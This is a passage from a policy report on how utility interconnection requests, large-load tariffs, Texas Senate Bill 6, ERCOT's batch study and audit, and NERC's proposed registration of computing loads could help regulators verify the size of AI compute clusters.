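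A compute threshold also becomes outdated, but in the opposite direction, because it covers more sites over time. In Epoch AI's site data, three sites had reached 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second by the end of September 2024, and about 30 had by the end of May 2026. The same data lists Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, which is 22 times the threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the site at 1.5 million, or 30 times. Better chips don't bring a large cluster below such a threshold, but the number of sites that must report keeps growing, and a regulator interested only in the frontier would have to raise the threshold.

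There is still a good case for using power to decide who must file. A utility can meter megawatts and has a commercial reason to measure them accurately. No comparable instrument at a site's boundary measures FLOP/s, so an operator close to a compute threshold could argue about precision, sparsity or which machines belong to the cluster. The definition of a megawatt also won't change in the next ten years, so a legislature can write a megawatt threshold into law without a conversion table.

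A practical approach is for the regulator to set the power threshold low and use chip declarations to work out the compute of the sites above it. A 20 MW cluster of Rubins has roughly as much compute as a 75 MW cluster of H100s. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, lowering the threshold from 75 to 20 MW offsets about four years of progress. The lower threshold would bring in more filings, many of them from data centers with little or no AI, but those sites could satisfy the regulator with a short statement of what equipment they run.

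## What do interconnection requests and utility contracts show?

A data center's first electrical records describe a plan, because the developer must request a grid connection long before anyone installs chips. The evidence improves as the customer commits money and the utility builds equipment. Only the meter readings, which come last, measure the power a cluster draws.

| Stage | What the record contains | Who holds it | What it shows about a cluster |
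|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A location, a rough number of megawatts, a hoped-for date | Utility | Almost nothing |
| Formal request | Applicant, site, peak load, planned growth | Utility | Someone is considering the site |
| Study | The lines and substations the load would need, their cost and timing | Utility, grid operator | The grid could serve this load by a certain date |
| Agreement | Contracted capacity, schedule of rising demand, payments, penalties | Utility, sometimes the state regulator | The customer will pay to have this much power available |
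| Construction | Substation designs, equipment orders, permits | Utility, permit office | The most that the connection can deliver |
| Energization | The date when power first flows | Utility | The site exists |
| Growth in stages | Monthly meter readings | Utility | How much grid power the site uses |

Utilities divide the interconnection process in different ways and often don't publish how it works, according to *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), a presentation by the economics consultancy Brattle. Grant Public Utility District in Washington state has proposed that applicants submit a plan for how their load will grow. Evergy's proposed rate plan in Missouri includes a timeline from a project's first assessment to its final connection.

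Dominion Energy, which serves much of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, has customers sign a letter authorizing engineering work on a substation, then a letter authorizing construction, and finally an electric service agreement. The customer takes on more of the cost with each signature. *Large Load Rate Designs* (2025) notes that Dominion's long-term resource plan gives the load at each stage. Outsiders can therefore separate signed agreements from early plans. But these figures are totals for the whole utility, so they can't confirm any one operator's declaration.

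In the study, engineers model the grid with the new load added and work out what upgrades it would need. A study for 300 MW shows that the utility could serve that much load at the site, not that the customer will use it. The completion date for the upgrades is more useful, because the site can't draw its full load from the grid before then. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for a region spanning 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, has proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

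A finished substation gives a firmer upper limit. If it has three transformers that can each carry 100 MW, and the utility wants the site to keep running when one fails, the substation can reliably deliver about 200 MW. The site's actual load may be well below that, because utilities leave room for expansion and sometimes serve neighboring customers from the same substation.

Energization shows that a site exists but says little about its size. A new campus may draw only a few megawatts at first, for construction and testing. If its monthly peak demand then rises in steps of about 60 MW, the operator is probably filling one hall after another. An official can compare these steps with the schedule in the declaration.

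A company may have a new cluster even if there is no recent interconnection request. It may have rented space in a building that the utility connected years ago, or installed AI chips on a campus with spare contracted capacity.

### Why request totals overstate what companies will build

Oncor, a Texas utility, had more than 180 GW of large load in its interconnection queue in May 2026, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2026). That is over nine times the facility power capacity of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. Georgia Power had more than 15 GW in April, about a twelfth as much, but its figure covers only customers that had committed to taking service, so the two utilities' customers may not build in that proportion.

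In Britain, the queue of projects seeking power has grown from 41 GW to 125 GW. Data centers account for at least 80 GW of that, and at full load they would use more power than the whole country does at its peak. The energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed requirements to stop speculative projects from securing scarce network capacity, as Bambridge (2026) reported in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*.

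Some of the excess comes from duplicate requests. A company that wants one 300 MW campus can apply to four utilities and build wherever it can get power soonest. The four utilities then have a total of 1,200 MW in requests for a project that will add at most 300 MW. Each request may be sincere, and no single utility can see the duplication in its own files.

RMI, an energy think tank, suggests in *Unpacking the PJM CIFP Decision* that state regulators have utilities ask applicants about similar requests in the same state and elsewhere in PJM's region. Some regulators may need new legal powers to do this, and RMI cites Texas's Senate Bill 6 as an example. A stakeholder comment in PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2025) proposed giving each project a unique number so that forecasters would count it only once. Such a number would also help an AI registry, because the operator could put it on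 its declaration and officials would know which utility file to compare with the declaration.

Other requests come from developers that don't have a customer yet. Land with a secure power supply is worth more to a data center company, so a developer can profit by obtaining a connection and selling the site. In an October 2025 letter, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, warned PJM's board about the risks of a data center "land rush". The letter discusses milestones such as site control, which means that the developer owns or leases the land. A developer with site control has chosen a location but may still have no tenant.

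Even requests for real projects tend to be too large. A developer has reason to ask for enough power for every building it might put on the site, because asking for more later could mean another study and wait.

Duplicate requests matter less for a cross-check than for a forecast. They inflate the regional total, but an official checking one declared site can ignore requests for places where nothing was built. An oversized request for the declared site is a bigger problem because it can make an exaggerated declaration look true.

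### How forecasters discount requests

RMI recommends that forecasters track five measures proposed by the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid experts. They are project realization (how many projects go ahead), energization date, load realization (how much of the requested power the finished sites use at peak), load ramping (how quickly they reach that level) and load factor (their average draw divided by their peak). With invented percentages, 1,000 MW of requests might shrink like this:

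| Adjustment | Share kept | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that go ahead | 50% | 500 MW |
| Peak use compared with the request | 70% | 350 MW |
| Growth completed by the forecast year | 60% | 210 MW |
| Average draw compared with the peak | 80% | 168 MW on average |

The resulting forecast may be a fair estimate for a region with many projects, but it is a poor guide to any single site. A 200 MW project with a 50% chance of completion adds 100 MW to the forecast, but it will probably draw either nothing or close to its planned load.

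The completion rate, or the share of requests that lead to finished projects, matters most but is hard to measure while queues are growing fast. Dividing completed projects by total requests gives too low a rate, because many requests are too new for developers to have finished building even if all of them were serious. Following all the requests from one year until each has entered service or dropped out is better, but it takes years, and the result reflects the fees and contract terms that applied when those developers filed.

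A recent revision in PJM's region shows how unstable the forecasts are. PJM planned to procure 6,800 MW of new generation because it expected a shortfall. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, the procurement could be as small as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A much smaller percentage cut in the forecasts could account for this 91% drop, because the shortfall is the difference between demand and supply, which are both much larger. The drop also isn't a withdrawal rate, since utilities can lower their forecasts when customers postpone or shrink projects as well as when they cancel them.

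Investor-owned utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build, and a high demand forecast can help justify more construction. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reported that stakeholders see the utilities' profit model as one obstacle to weeding out speculative projects. A registry therefore has reason to trust a utility's meter readings and signed contracts more than its forecasts.

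### How large-load tariffs make a request more informative

A tariff is a utility's published set of prices and conditions, which a state regulator usually has to approve. Large-load tariffs add terms that make it expensive to reserve power and not use it. Upfront study payments discourage applicants who are merely curious, and collateral, such as a bank guarantee, screens out those without financial backing. Minimum payments discourage customers from requesting too much power, and exit fees discourage them from leaving early. A ramp schedule sets how quickly demand must rise to the contracted level, which lets officials compare metered demand with the megawatts due by each date. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists verification of the ramp-up as a separate tool. Without verification, the schedule shows only how much power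 the customer has promised to use.

In 2026, researchers at Berkeley Lab and Brattle updated their January 2025 review of these terms. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reports that they used a tracker from the company Halcyon, which had listed 264 large-load tariff filings by August 17. The researchers analyzed 55 of those filings and found 18 recurring elements. The 264 filings include proposals as well as active tariffs, and some of the customers are factories, so the total isn't the number of data center tariffs in force.

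They classed eight elements as established, meaning that these have appeared in more than two-thirds of large-load tariffs since before the earlier review. Minimum contract lengths, minimum payments and collateral are among them. Another five are becoming more common and appear in up to two-thirds of recent tariffs:

- upfront payment for system studies
- a set period for reaching full load
- conditions for changing the contracted capacity
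- exit fees
- "hold harmless" clauses, under which the customer makes up any shortfall between what the utility recovers and what the service costs

Minimum contract terms are also getting longer, from a typical five years in tariffs from before 2025 to 12 years in those proposed since. The American Public Power Association gives these figures as medians, while Utility Dive calls them averages. The minimum is five years in one Entergy Louisiana tariff and 20 years in a proposal from El Paso Electric.

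An earlier count by RMI found these protections much less often. Of 65 state-level tariffs, 37 mentioned collateral, 31 exit fees, 24 minimum monthly payments and 22 minimum contract lengths. Minimum contract lengths appeared in about a third of the tariffs RMI counted but in more than two-thirds of those Berkeley Lab and Brattle examined. The two counts covered different sets of tariffs and may have defined the terms differently, so the gap doesn't show a sudden change in practice. A regulator who wants to know how much a customer risked by asking for 200 MW has to read the tariff that applies to the customer's site.

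Canary Media reports that such terms can help remove speculative proposals from the queues. The incentive is clear, but the number of tariffs with a given clause doesn't measure how many applicants that clause has deterred.

The minimum size for these tariffs ranges from 0.3 to 150 MW. The average has risen since early 2025, but an AI registry would need it to fall as chips become more efficient. A site just under 150 MW would still have a utility contract and a meter, but the contract might not include minimum payments or a ramp schedule.

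Some tariffs apply the threshold to each site, and others apply it to a customer's combined load at several sites. Combining the loads stops a company from avoiding the tariff by splitting its load across sites. However, if a registry receives only the combined megawatts, its records won't show how much power each cluster has.

### A worked reading of AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio's terms, for example, include a 12-year contract, including a ramp of up to four years, and a minimum billing demand of 85%, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). AEP Ohio may suspend service to a customer that materially exceeds its contract. A financial sponsor that co-signs the agreement also counts as a customer. Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs* adds that customers pay all construction costs if they cancel or delay by more than 12 months.

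The hypothetical campus described earlier had 180 MW of contracted capacity and a highest metered demand of 133 MW. Under AEP Ohio's terms, once the ramp was over, it would have to pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, or 153 MW, even if it stood empty. Billing demand, the amount a customer pays for, can therefore be higher than metered demand. An official who saw only the bill might take 153 MW for the site's peak draw and overstate it by 15%.

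The contract is better evidence of an upper limit. Because AEP Ohio can cut off a customer for material overuse, the campus is unlikely to draw much more than 180 MW from the grid for long. If the campus had no power plant of its own and a peak PUE of 1.2, 180 MW could power GB200s equivalent to up to about 182,000 H100s. But it has gas turbines, which raise the limit, and the tariff doesn't give their size.

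The minimum payment also burdens some customers more than others. Suppose the utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of billing demand. The campus would pay $200,000 a month for the 20 MW between its metered peak and the minimum, which is little for the owner of AI chips worth billions of dollars. A speculator with the same contract and no tenant would owe $1.53 million a month with no rent to cover it. Minimum payments are therefore good evidence that a customer is serious, but an AI company can easily afford to reserve more than it needs.

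Ameren Missouri's tariff is more flexible. It covers customers with a monthly demand of at least 75 MW and sets a minimum term of 12 years, plus an optional ramp-up period of up to five years. A customer can cut its contracted capacity by up to 20% without paying the fee that applies to larger reductions, so a contract for 180 MW could fall to 144 MW. The customer must also give 36 months' notice if it doesn't want to renew, which would warn a regulator that a cluster might close or move.

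Both tariffs are public, but they contain only the general rules. The details a regulator needs are in the agreement each customer signs, which gives the customer's name, the site, the contracted megawatts and the dates of the ramp. Utilities and their customers commonly keep these details confidential. RMI acknowledges that confidentiality can limit even a state commission's oversight of data from these agreements, and suggests legislation where it does. Without the agreement, an outsider knows that an AEP Ohio customer on these terms must pay for 85% of its contracted capacity, but not what that capacity is.

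Some customers may also get special terms. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) examines how utilities can give large technology companies discounts and recover the cost from everyone else. A discount would make contracted megawatts a weaker sign of commitment, because reserving too much would cost the customer less. So an official needs to see a contract's price terms as well as its capacity.

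### The Energy Department's call for continuous tracking

A project's records are often kept in separate files, and nobody is required to combine them. A utility may know that a customer has asked for less power, while a state regulator is still using last year's forecast and a permit office has the original plans. In an October 2026 filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, the US Department of Energy argued for the ability to track continuously whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) described the filing as rare.

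The department's concern was cost. PJM's planned procurement would fund new power plants, and the department wants the large customers that make them necessary to pay for them. If a data center company drops out after construction of a plant has begun, someone has to know whose forecast justified it. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), also calls for "accurate and transparent demand information". The department's filing states a position and doesn't require PJM or any utility to track anything. PJM (2026) had already proposed its own large load registry in an August filing.

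Tracking for this purpose would still give an AI registry much of what it needs. An official could see that a campus had gone from a 390 MW request to a 180 MW contract, and ask why the operator still declared 390 MW. The system would have to keep one identifier for each project through changes of owner or name, and record the megawatts and date at each change. A status of "reduced" alone would not show whether the project lost one building or nearly all of them.

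It would also need a clear definition of a project. In June, a FERC (2026) order to PJM suggested that a large load could be defined as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, whether it has one grid connection or several. Under that definition, a company couldn't avoid the threshold by giving a 120 MW site three 40 MW connections. But three separate 40 MW sites would each fall below it, even if one company owned them all and filled them with the newest chips.

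## What must large electricity users disclose in Texas?

Texas has put several of these terms into state law. Senate Bill 6 governs how very large customers connect to the state's main grid. It took effect on June 20, 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT and writes the detailed rules.

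Under the final text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, the commission's standards should support business, keep the grid reliable, and limit the risk that utilities build lines for customers who never arrive. A Texas Legislature committee analysis also lists more credible load forecasts and fewer outages for households as goals. The law isn't meant to measure compute. Its final text doesn't use the term "data center", and a steel mill of the same size would have much the same duties.

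### Duties under Senate Bill 6

The law covers customers who request a new or larger connection that would take the total load at a single site above 75 MW. A customer with a 70 MW site who requests another 10 MW is therefore covered. If a developer sells a project, the duties pass to the buyer.

The commission can choose a lower threshold only if the law's purposes require it. Those purposes don't include counting AI clusters or keeping pace with more efficient chips.

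| What the customer provides | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of site control, such as a deed or lease | Utility | During the interconnection process |
| Study fee of at least $100,000 | Utility | For the first screening study, and again if the customer wants more capacity |
| Similar requests elsewhere in Texas | Utility, which may share them only with the commission and ERCOT | During the interconnection process |
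| Financial commitment, such as a deposit per megawatt | Utility | On terms the commission sets |
| Backup generation | Utility, which must inform ERCOT | Once the site has its connection |
| Plan to draw power directly from an existing power plant | ERCOT, from the plant's owner | Before the arrangement starts |

ERCOT can also obtain other information that utilities collect under these standards, for use in transmission planning.

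To identify duplicate applications, Texas requires a customer to tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request in the state that, if approved, would make it change, delay or withdraw its current one. A company that wanted one 300 MW campus and applied to four Texas utilities would have to disclose this to all four, but it wouldn't have to mention applications in Oklahoma or Louisiana. It can also withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, so a utility may learn that another request exists but not where it is or how large it is.

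The law counts generators as backup if they can't export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. The hypothetical campus from the start of this report has 150 MW of diesel generators and a peak demand of 208 MW, or 72% coverage, so its operator would have to report them. With 100 MW of diesel and no gas turbines, it would fall just short of half. Epoch AI has observed that the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than peak demand, so some of them could fall below 50%. The definition doesn't mention diesel or emergency use, so it could also include gas turbines that run every day, provided they can't export.

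ERCOT needs this information for emergencies. After it has used nearly all the reserves available through the market, it can have the utility order these customers to run their generators or cut their load.

Another provision on curtailment has no 75 MW minimum. Utilities must be able to cut off any customer that connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. They must install any equipment this requires before the customer connects. Utilities will therefore also have records of the curtailment arrangements for some data centers below 75 MW. ERCOT must also set up a service that pays customers of 75 MW or more to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice.

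When a large customer wants to draw power directly from an existing plant, ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or impose conditions, and if it does nothing, the arrangement counts as approved. The commission's rule *16 TAC §25.205* implements this part of Senate Bill 6. In July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that it reduce its load quickly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The commission must post its decisions on such arrangements online, without confidential details, which makes them the easiest part of the bill for outsiders to follow.

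### The fight over the interconnection rule

The law left the most important details to commission rule 25.194. *PUCT Signals Major Changes Ahead for Large Load Interconnection in Texas* (Suazo and Lahoti, 2026) describes a workshop the commission held in January 2026 with utilities, ERCOT, large customers and trade associations. A strict draft of the rule followed in March. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it required customers to pay a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and a deposit of the same amount before the utility would begin a study. For a 300 MW campus, the fee and the deposit would each be $15 million.

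According to an article on Mondaq, a customer that withdrew would have lost 80% of what remained of its deposit after the utility covered its costs. To get the rest of its deposit back in full, a customer would have had to run at its contracted peak demand for five years. A refund on those terms would have been strong evidence of a site's size, because the site would have had to use the megawatts in its contract. The statute itself ties refunds to load-growth milestones and sustained operation, so refund records should be useful whatever period the commission finally chose.

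Greenberg Traurig warned that the draft would also reduce utilities' earnings, potentially by a significant amount. The fees and forfeited deposits would have reduced the investment on which utilities earn a return. A smaller investment base generally means lower bills for households and everyone else who pays for the grid. Senate Bill 6 also requires the commission to review how it allocates transmission costs, and to amend its rules by the end of 2026.

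The commission adopted a softer rule in September, which dropped the non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for energization (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). According to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), the study charge is a flat $100,000, and a customer can be up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The March draft had a six-month grace period for missed milestones.

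These changes make the records less informative. A speculative request for 300 MW no longer carries a $15 million fee, and ERCOT may keep counting capacity for a site that was due to open almost two years earlier. An official who wants to check a declaration against contracted capacity should also ask the utility whether the site has started drawing power.

Data centers and other large industrial users have also challenged ERCOT's authority, arguing that it has no power to regulate retail customers of any size. They were objecting to rules Texas approved in July 2026 that require large loads to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. One industry representative told E&E News that compliance would cost members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt (*Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). Large users could make a similar argument against questions ERCOT asks them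 directly, but it would be weaker against Senate Bill 6, which has customers report to their utility and explicitly gives ERCOT access to that information.

### ERCOT's queue and the first batch

ERCOT had an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests in August 2026 (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). That is about 5.5 times its record demand of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023 (The Energy Mag, *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests*, 2026). In October 2025, requests totaled just over 200 GW, up from under 72 GW eleven months earlier, and data centers and cryptocurrency mines accounted for more than 80% of them (Henry, *Large Load Update*).

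Companies won't build most of this, for the reasons in the previous section. Henry counted 80 projects of more than 1 GW each in October 2025. Even in November 2026, only one site in Epoch AI's ranking had that much IT power.

On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new process for handling large electricity requests, according to its announcement, *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026). ERCOT will study projects of 75 MW or more together in batches instead of evaluating each one separately, a process that officials said had become "lengthy and repetitive", according to Utility Dive. The first batch is a one-time transitional study called Batch Zero. It includes about 300 projects, 90% of them data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

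ERCOT sorts the applicants into three groups. "Base loads" and "studied loads" take part in Batch Zero under different entry requirements, and the rest don't qualify. ERCOT also uses the classification in its load forecast. Developers had to submit their documents to the utility by July 10 for base loads and July 24 for studied loads. These include the disclosures on similar requests and backup generation, and information on permits, construction progress and power procurement.

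ERCOT's study results are due by April 9, 2027. ERCOT's list of accepted projects will be far more useful to an AI registry than the 474 GW total, because each listed project has passed some test of readiness.

### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to verify and audit all data centers in the interconnection process. The order requires details of who owns and controls each project, and any project that doesn't comply "must be denied" a connection, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, also lists finances, water use and effects on the community among the topics covered.

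A presentation that ERCOT (2026) gave to the commission on August 20 explains how the audit works. For projects in Batch Zero that don't yet have power, ERCOT asks the utilities for proof that the developer meets the entry requirements. Many of these rest on an attestation, a legal declaration by the developer, and ERCOT can ask for documents to support it:

- for site control, a deed, lease or purchase agreement
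- for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, purchase orders and delivery schedules
- for the end customer, an electric service agreement or a binding contract
- for affiliated companies, ownership documents and an organizational chart

ERCOT may also inspect sites that want to connect before April 2027. It must give developers a chance to explain inconsistencies, and it will remove projects that fail or don't respond.

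This is close to the cross-check an AI registry would need, although ERCOT checks whether a project is real, not how much compute it will have. A registry could similarly ask for chip purchase orders and delivery schedules. ERCOT's penalty also matters to applicants, since a data center without a grid connection may have no power.

During the audit, ERCOT has paused approvals for new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Through the end of 2026, the pause affects 17 sites that have completed every other step. Their expected combined peak demand over five years is 6,608 MW, which is 1.4% of the queue and an average of 389 MW per site. An official looking for new clusters in Texas could start with these 17 sites, but would have to exclude the cryptocurrency mines and allow for the load building up over several years.

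The audit's second part, a community impact survey, also covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet energized. It went to more than 400 projects, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026). ERCOT wants to publish the projects' electricity demand, water use and noise levels, but *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026) reported on December 3 that only six had agreed. ERCOT is due to file reports on both parts of the audit on December 10.

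### What ERCOT's technical form adds

Engineers ask the questions that are most useful for estimating compute. In December 2025, an ERCOT working group accepted a new version of a survey for large loads (ERCOT, 2025). Its 69 questions help engineers model how a site will behave when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. Customers can leave some questions unanswered until the site goes into service.

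Large electricity users report on the form the type of load, total megawatts and a schedule of growth by month or year. They also report what percentage of the load is servers, what percentage is cooling, and how the split changes with the seasons. An official can use these percentages to estimate IT power, which a utility's meter can't measure. The two finished buildings of the hypothetical campus have 260 MW of facility power capacity. If servers account for 77% of the load at peak, the buildings' IT power capacity is 200 MW.

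The official should use the summer percentage. Servers take 83% of the campus's power on average over the year, and using that figure would give 216 MW, which is 8% too high.

Answers to other questions give hints about the computing itself. In one, the customer states how far and how fast the load will swing because of "machine learning computational process". Large training runs can cause such swings because thousands of chips start and stop work together. In another, the customer states how much computing the operator could move to a data center outside ERCOT's region, which could point to related sites. If a study of certain electrical oscillations is needed, the customer must also give the manufacturer and model of the load's power supply, which could narrow down the type of server.

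The form has no question about the number or model of the chips. Chip type was the largest source of error in converting megawatts to compute, so even complete and truthful answers leave a wide range of possible compute. For 200 MW of IT power, the range runs from about 96,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's Ascend mix to 708,000 with Rubins at Nvidia's density. Ruling out Huawei chips and assuming H100s are the oldest likely type raises the lower end only to about 138,000.

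The quality of the answers may be a problem too. Developers in Batch Zero also had to send ERCOT a computer model of how their load behaves. By August 20, ERCOT had reviewed 290 models and found only about 18% acceptable on the first try. This low rate is weak evidence of whether developers report their megawatts correctly, but it suggests that a registry should expect to send back many technical filings.

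| What a compute registry needs | Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT's form and Batch Zero documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip models and numbers | No | No |
| IT power | No | Can be estimated from total load and server share |
| Facility power | Requested load only | Total load and growth schedule |
| End user | No | Customer for the electricity, for some projects |
| Type of computing | No | Type of load and expected swings |
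| Power actually drawn | Indirectly, through refund milestones | No |

The end user in Batch Zero is the customer that will take the electricity, which may not be the company that uses the chips. If Amazon's New Carlisle site were in Texas and Amazon bought the power itself, ERCOT's confirmation would concern Amazon, and Anthropic, which uses the site, would not have to be named. The confirmation does help exclude speculators who have no customer.

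An operator might understate a cluster's size to an AI regulator, but it can't ask the utility for much less power than the cluster needs without leaving some chips idle or finding another source of electricity. It can more easily ask for far too much, especially now that the commission has dropped the non-refundable fee. The filings are therefore better at exposing a declaration that is too low than one that is too high.

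### Clusters that the law misses

Senate Bill 6's disclosure duties for large loads do not apply to sites with a total load of 75 MW or less. ERCOT calls sites of at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW "medium loads". In April 2026 it knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of this size seeking connections, totaling about 8,766 MW. Their average load is 56 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is enough to power GB200s equivalent to about 56,000 H100s, or Rubins equivalent to 103,000 to 164,000 H100s.

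The average doesn't show how many developers chose a size just under 75 MW to avoid the rules. The threshold applies to each site separately, so a company can also build two 70 MW sites without the law covering either. The community impact survey does cover medium loads, but it is part of a one-time audit. The pause doesn't apply to these sites, and utilities will continue to connect them through their own procedures.

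The new standards also don't apply to sites connected earlier until they ask for more power. Suppose a company connected a 200 MW cryptocurrency mine in 2022 and now replaces the machines with AI chips. If the site stays within its existing capacity, the company can create a large AI cluster without an interconnection request. Texas registers such mines separately, but Senate Bill 6 doesn't require the owner to report the new equipment.

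A data center that generates all its own power and has no grid connection makes no interconnection request. The notice required for a data center beside a power plant may not cover it either, because that notice applies only to stand-alone plants that had registered with ERCOT by September 1, 2025. A developer that builds a new gas plant and a data center together therefore doesn't have to send it. Plants in which the data center's parent company owned a majority stake on January 1, 2025 are also exempt.

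The large-load standards apply only in ERCOT's region, which covers most of Texas. El Paso, where Meta is building a data center, is on the western US grid. A registry that relied on ERCOT's files would miss that site, whatever its size, and would have to get its records from the local utility, El Paso Electric.

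## Which grid bodies are registering large computing loads?

El Paso is outside ERCOT's region but is subject to the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the whole continental US grid. NERC wants the owners and operators of large data centers to register with it and supply technical data. PJM has proposed a separate registry of all large customers in its region. Both registries are meant to prevent blackouts and power shortages, so an AI regulator would be using records designed for another purpose.

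### Who runs and polices the US grid

Utilities own the local lines. In much of the country, a regional grid operator such as PJM or ERCOT coordinates many companies' power plants and high-voltage lines so that supply matches demand at every moment. State commissions regulate retail electricity service, while FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets and supervises NERC.

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC drafts reliability standards with the industry and FERC approves them. Once approved, either body can enforce them. FERC gave NERC this role in 2006. Six regional organizations, including the Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE), do much of the daily work. Texas RE (2026) notes that federal regulations require every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system outside Alaska and Hawaii to register. The bulk power system is the high-voltage network and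 the power plants that keep it stable. In practice, NERC's criteria determine who has to register, and so far they have excluded data centers.

### Why data centers became a reliability problem

In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Virginia disturbed the grid's voltage, and nearby data centers stopped drawing power. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load across 60 points and 25 substations, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). Data centers protect their equipment from low voltage by switching to batteries and then to backup generators. The servers can keep running, but the grid suddenly has far more generation than it needs, which pushes up voltage and frequency.

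A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in Dominion's territory. PJM's total load fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The drop was 2.5 times the loss in 2024. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability, but the event was still the largest of its kind in PJM's history, according to Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). In Texas, Wilson and colleagues count more than 25 incidents in which ERCOT lost between 100 and 450 MW of large computing loads.

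Grid companies can observe these loads in some detail. The 2024 loss averaged 25 MW per point and 60 MW per substation, so their records can pick out connections far smaller than the largest AI sites. But those records don't show what each connection supplies. Compute Law Blog describes the 60 points as 60 AI data centers, although one campus can have several connections, and a drop in power doesn't show what the servers were computing.

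Grid companies also know less about when a site will disconnect than about how much power it draws, because customers choose their own equipment's disconnection settings. According to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, a NERC working group concluded that the companies already on NERC's register can't adequately address several serious risks posed by large loads. The group therefore recommended registering the large loads themselves.

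These events also affect how to read meter records. If a site's metered demand falls to zero for an hour, its cluster may have run on diesel throughout. The 2026 event shows that data centers in Dominion's territory were drawing at least 3.8 GW from the grid just before the fault.

### From 20 MW to 50 MW

On April 1, 2026, NERC proposed to register "computational load entities", meaning companies that receive power for computing or that host others who do. NERC (2026) set three conditions:

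- the site contributes to a total connected load of at least 20 MW
- it connects to the bulk power system at a single point, at 60 kV or more
- it hosts at least 1 MW of computing load

NERC's definition of computing load was practically the same as that of IT power. The 1 MW minimum was meant to exclude sites with trivial amounts of computing, but it was low enough that a 20 MW factory with a big server room might have had to register.

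While this draft was open for comment, NERC issued an alert on May 4 at the highest of its three levels. It went to grid operators, transmission companies and others already on the register. They had to confirm receipt by May 11 and, by August 3, answer 30 questions about how they modeled, studied, monitored and operated large computing loads. Recipients must respond to an alert but don't have to take the actions it recommends. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) describes the alert as an interim measure while NERC considered registering the customers themselves.

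FERC then made NERC's timetable binding. Its July 16 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), directed NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026. FERC expected the registration rules by the same date and a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC had already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". The order didn't set a size threshold.

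On August 19, NERC published a revised proposal that raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. It replaced the computational load entity with two categories, the Computational Load Owner, which owns and maintains the site, and the Computational Load Operator, which runs it. A site run by a contractor could therefore have two registered companies. The company that uses the chips doesn't have to be the owner or the operator.

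The 1 MW test is also gone. A site now qualifies if it "primarily contains" IT infrastructure for software services, AI, cryptocurrency mining or other data center computing. The new test is simpler to apply, but owners no longer need to know a site's IT power to tell whether they must register it.

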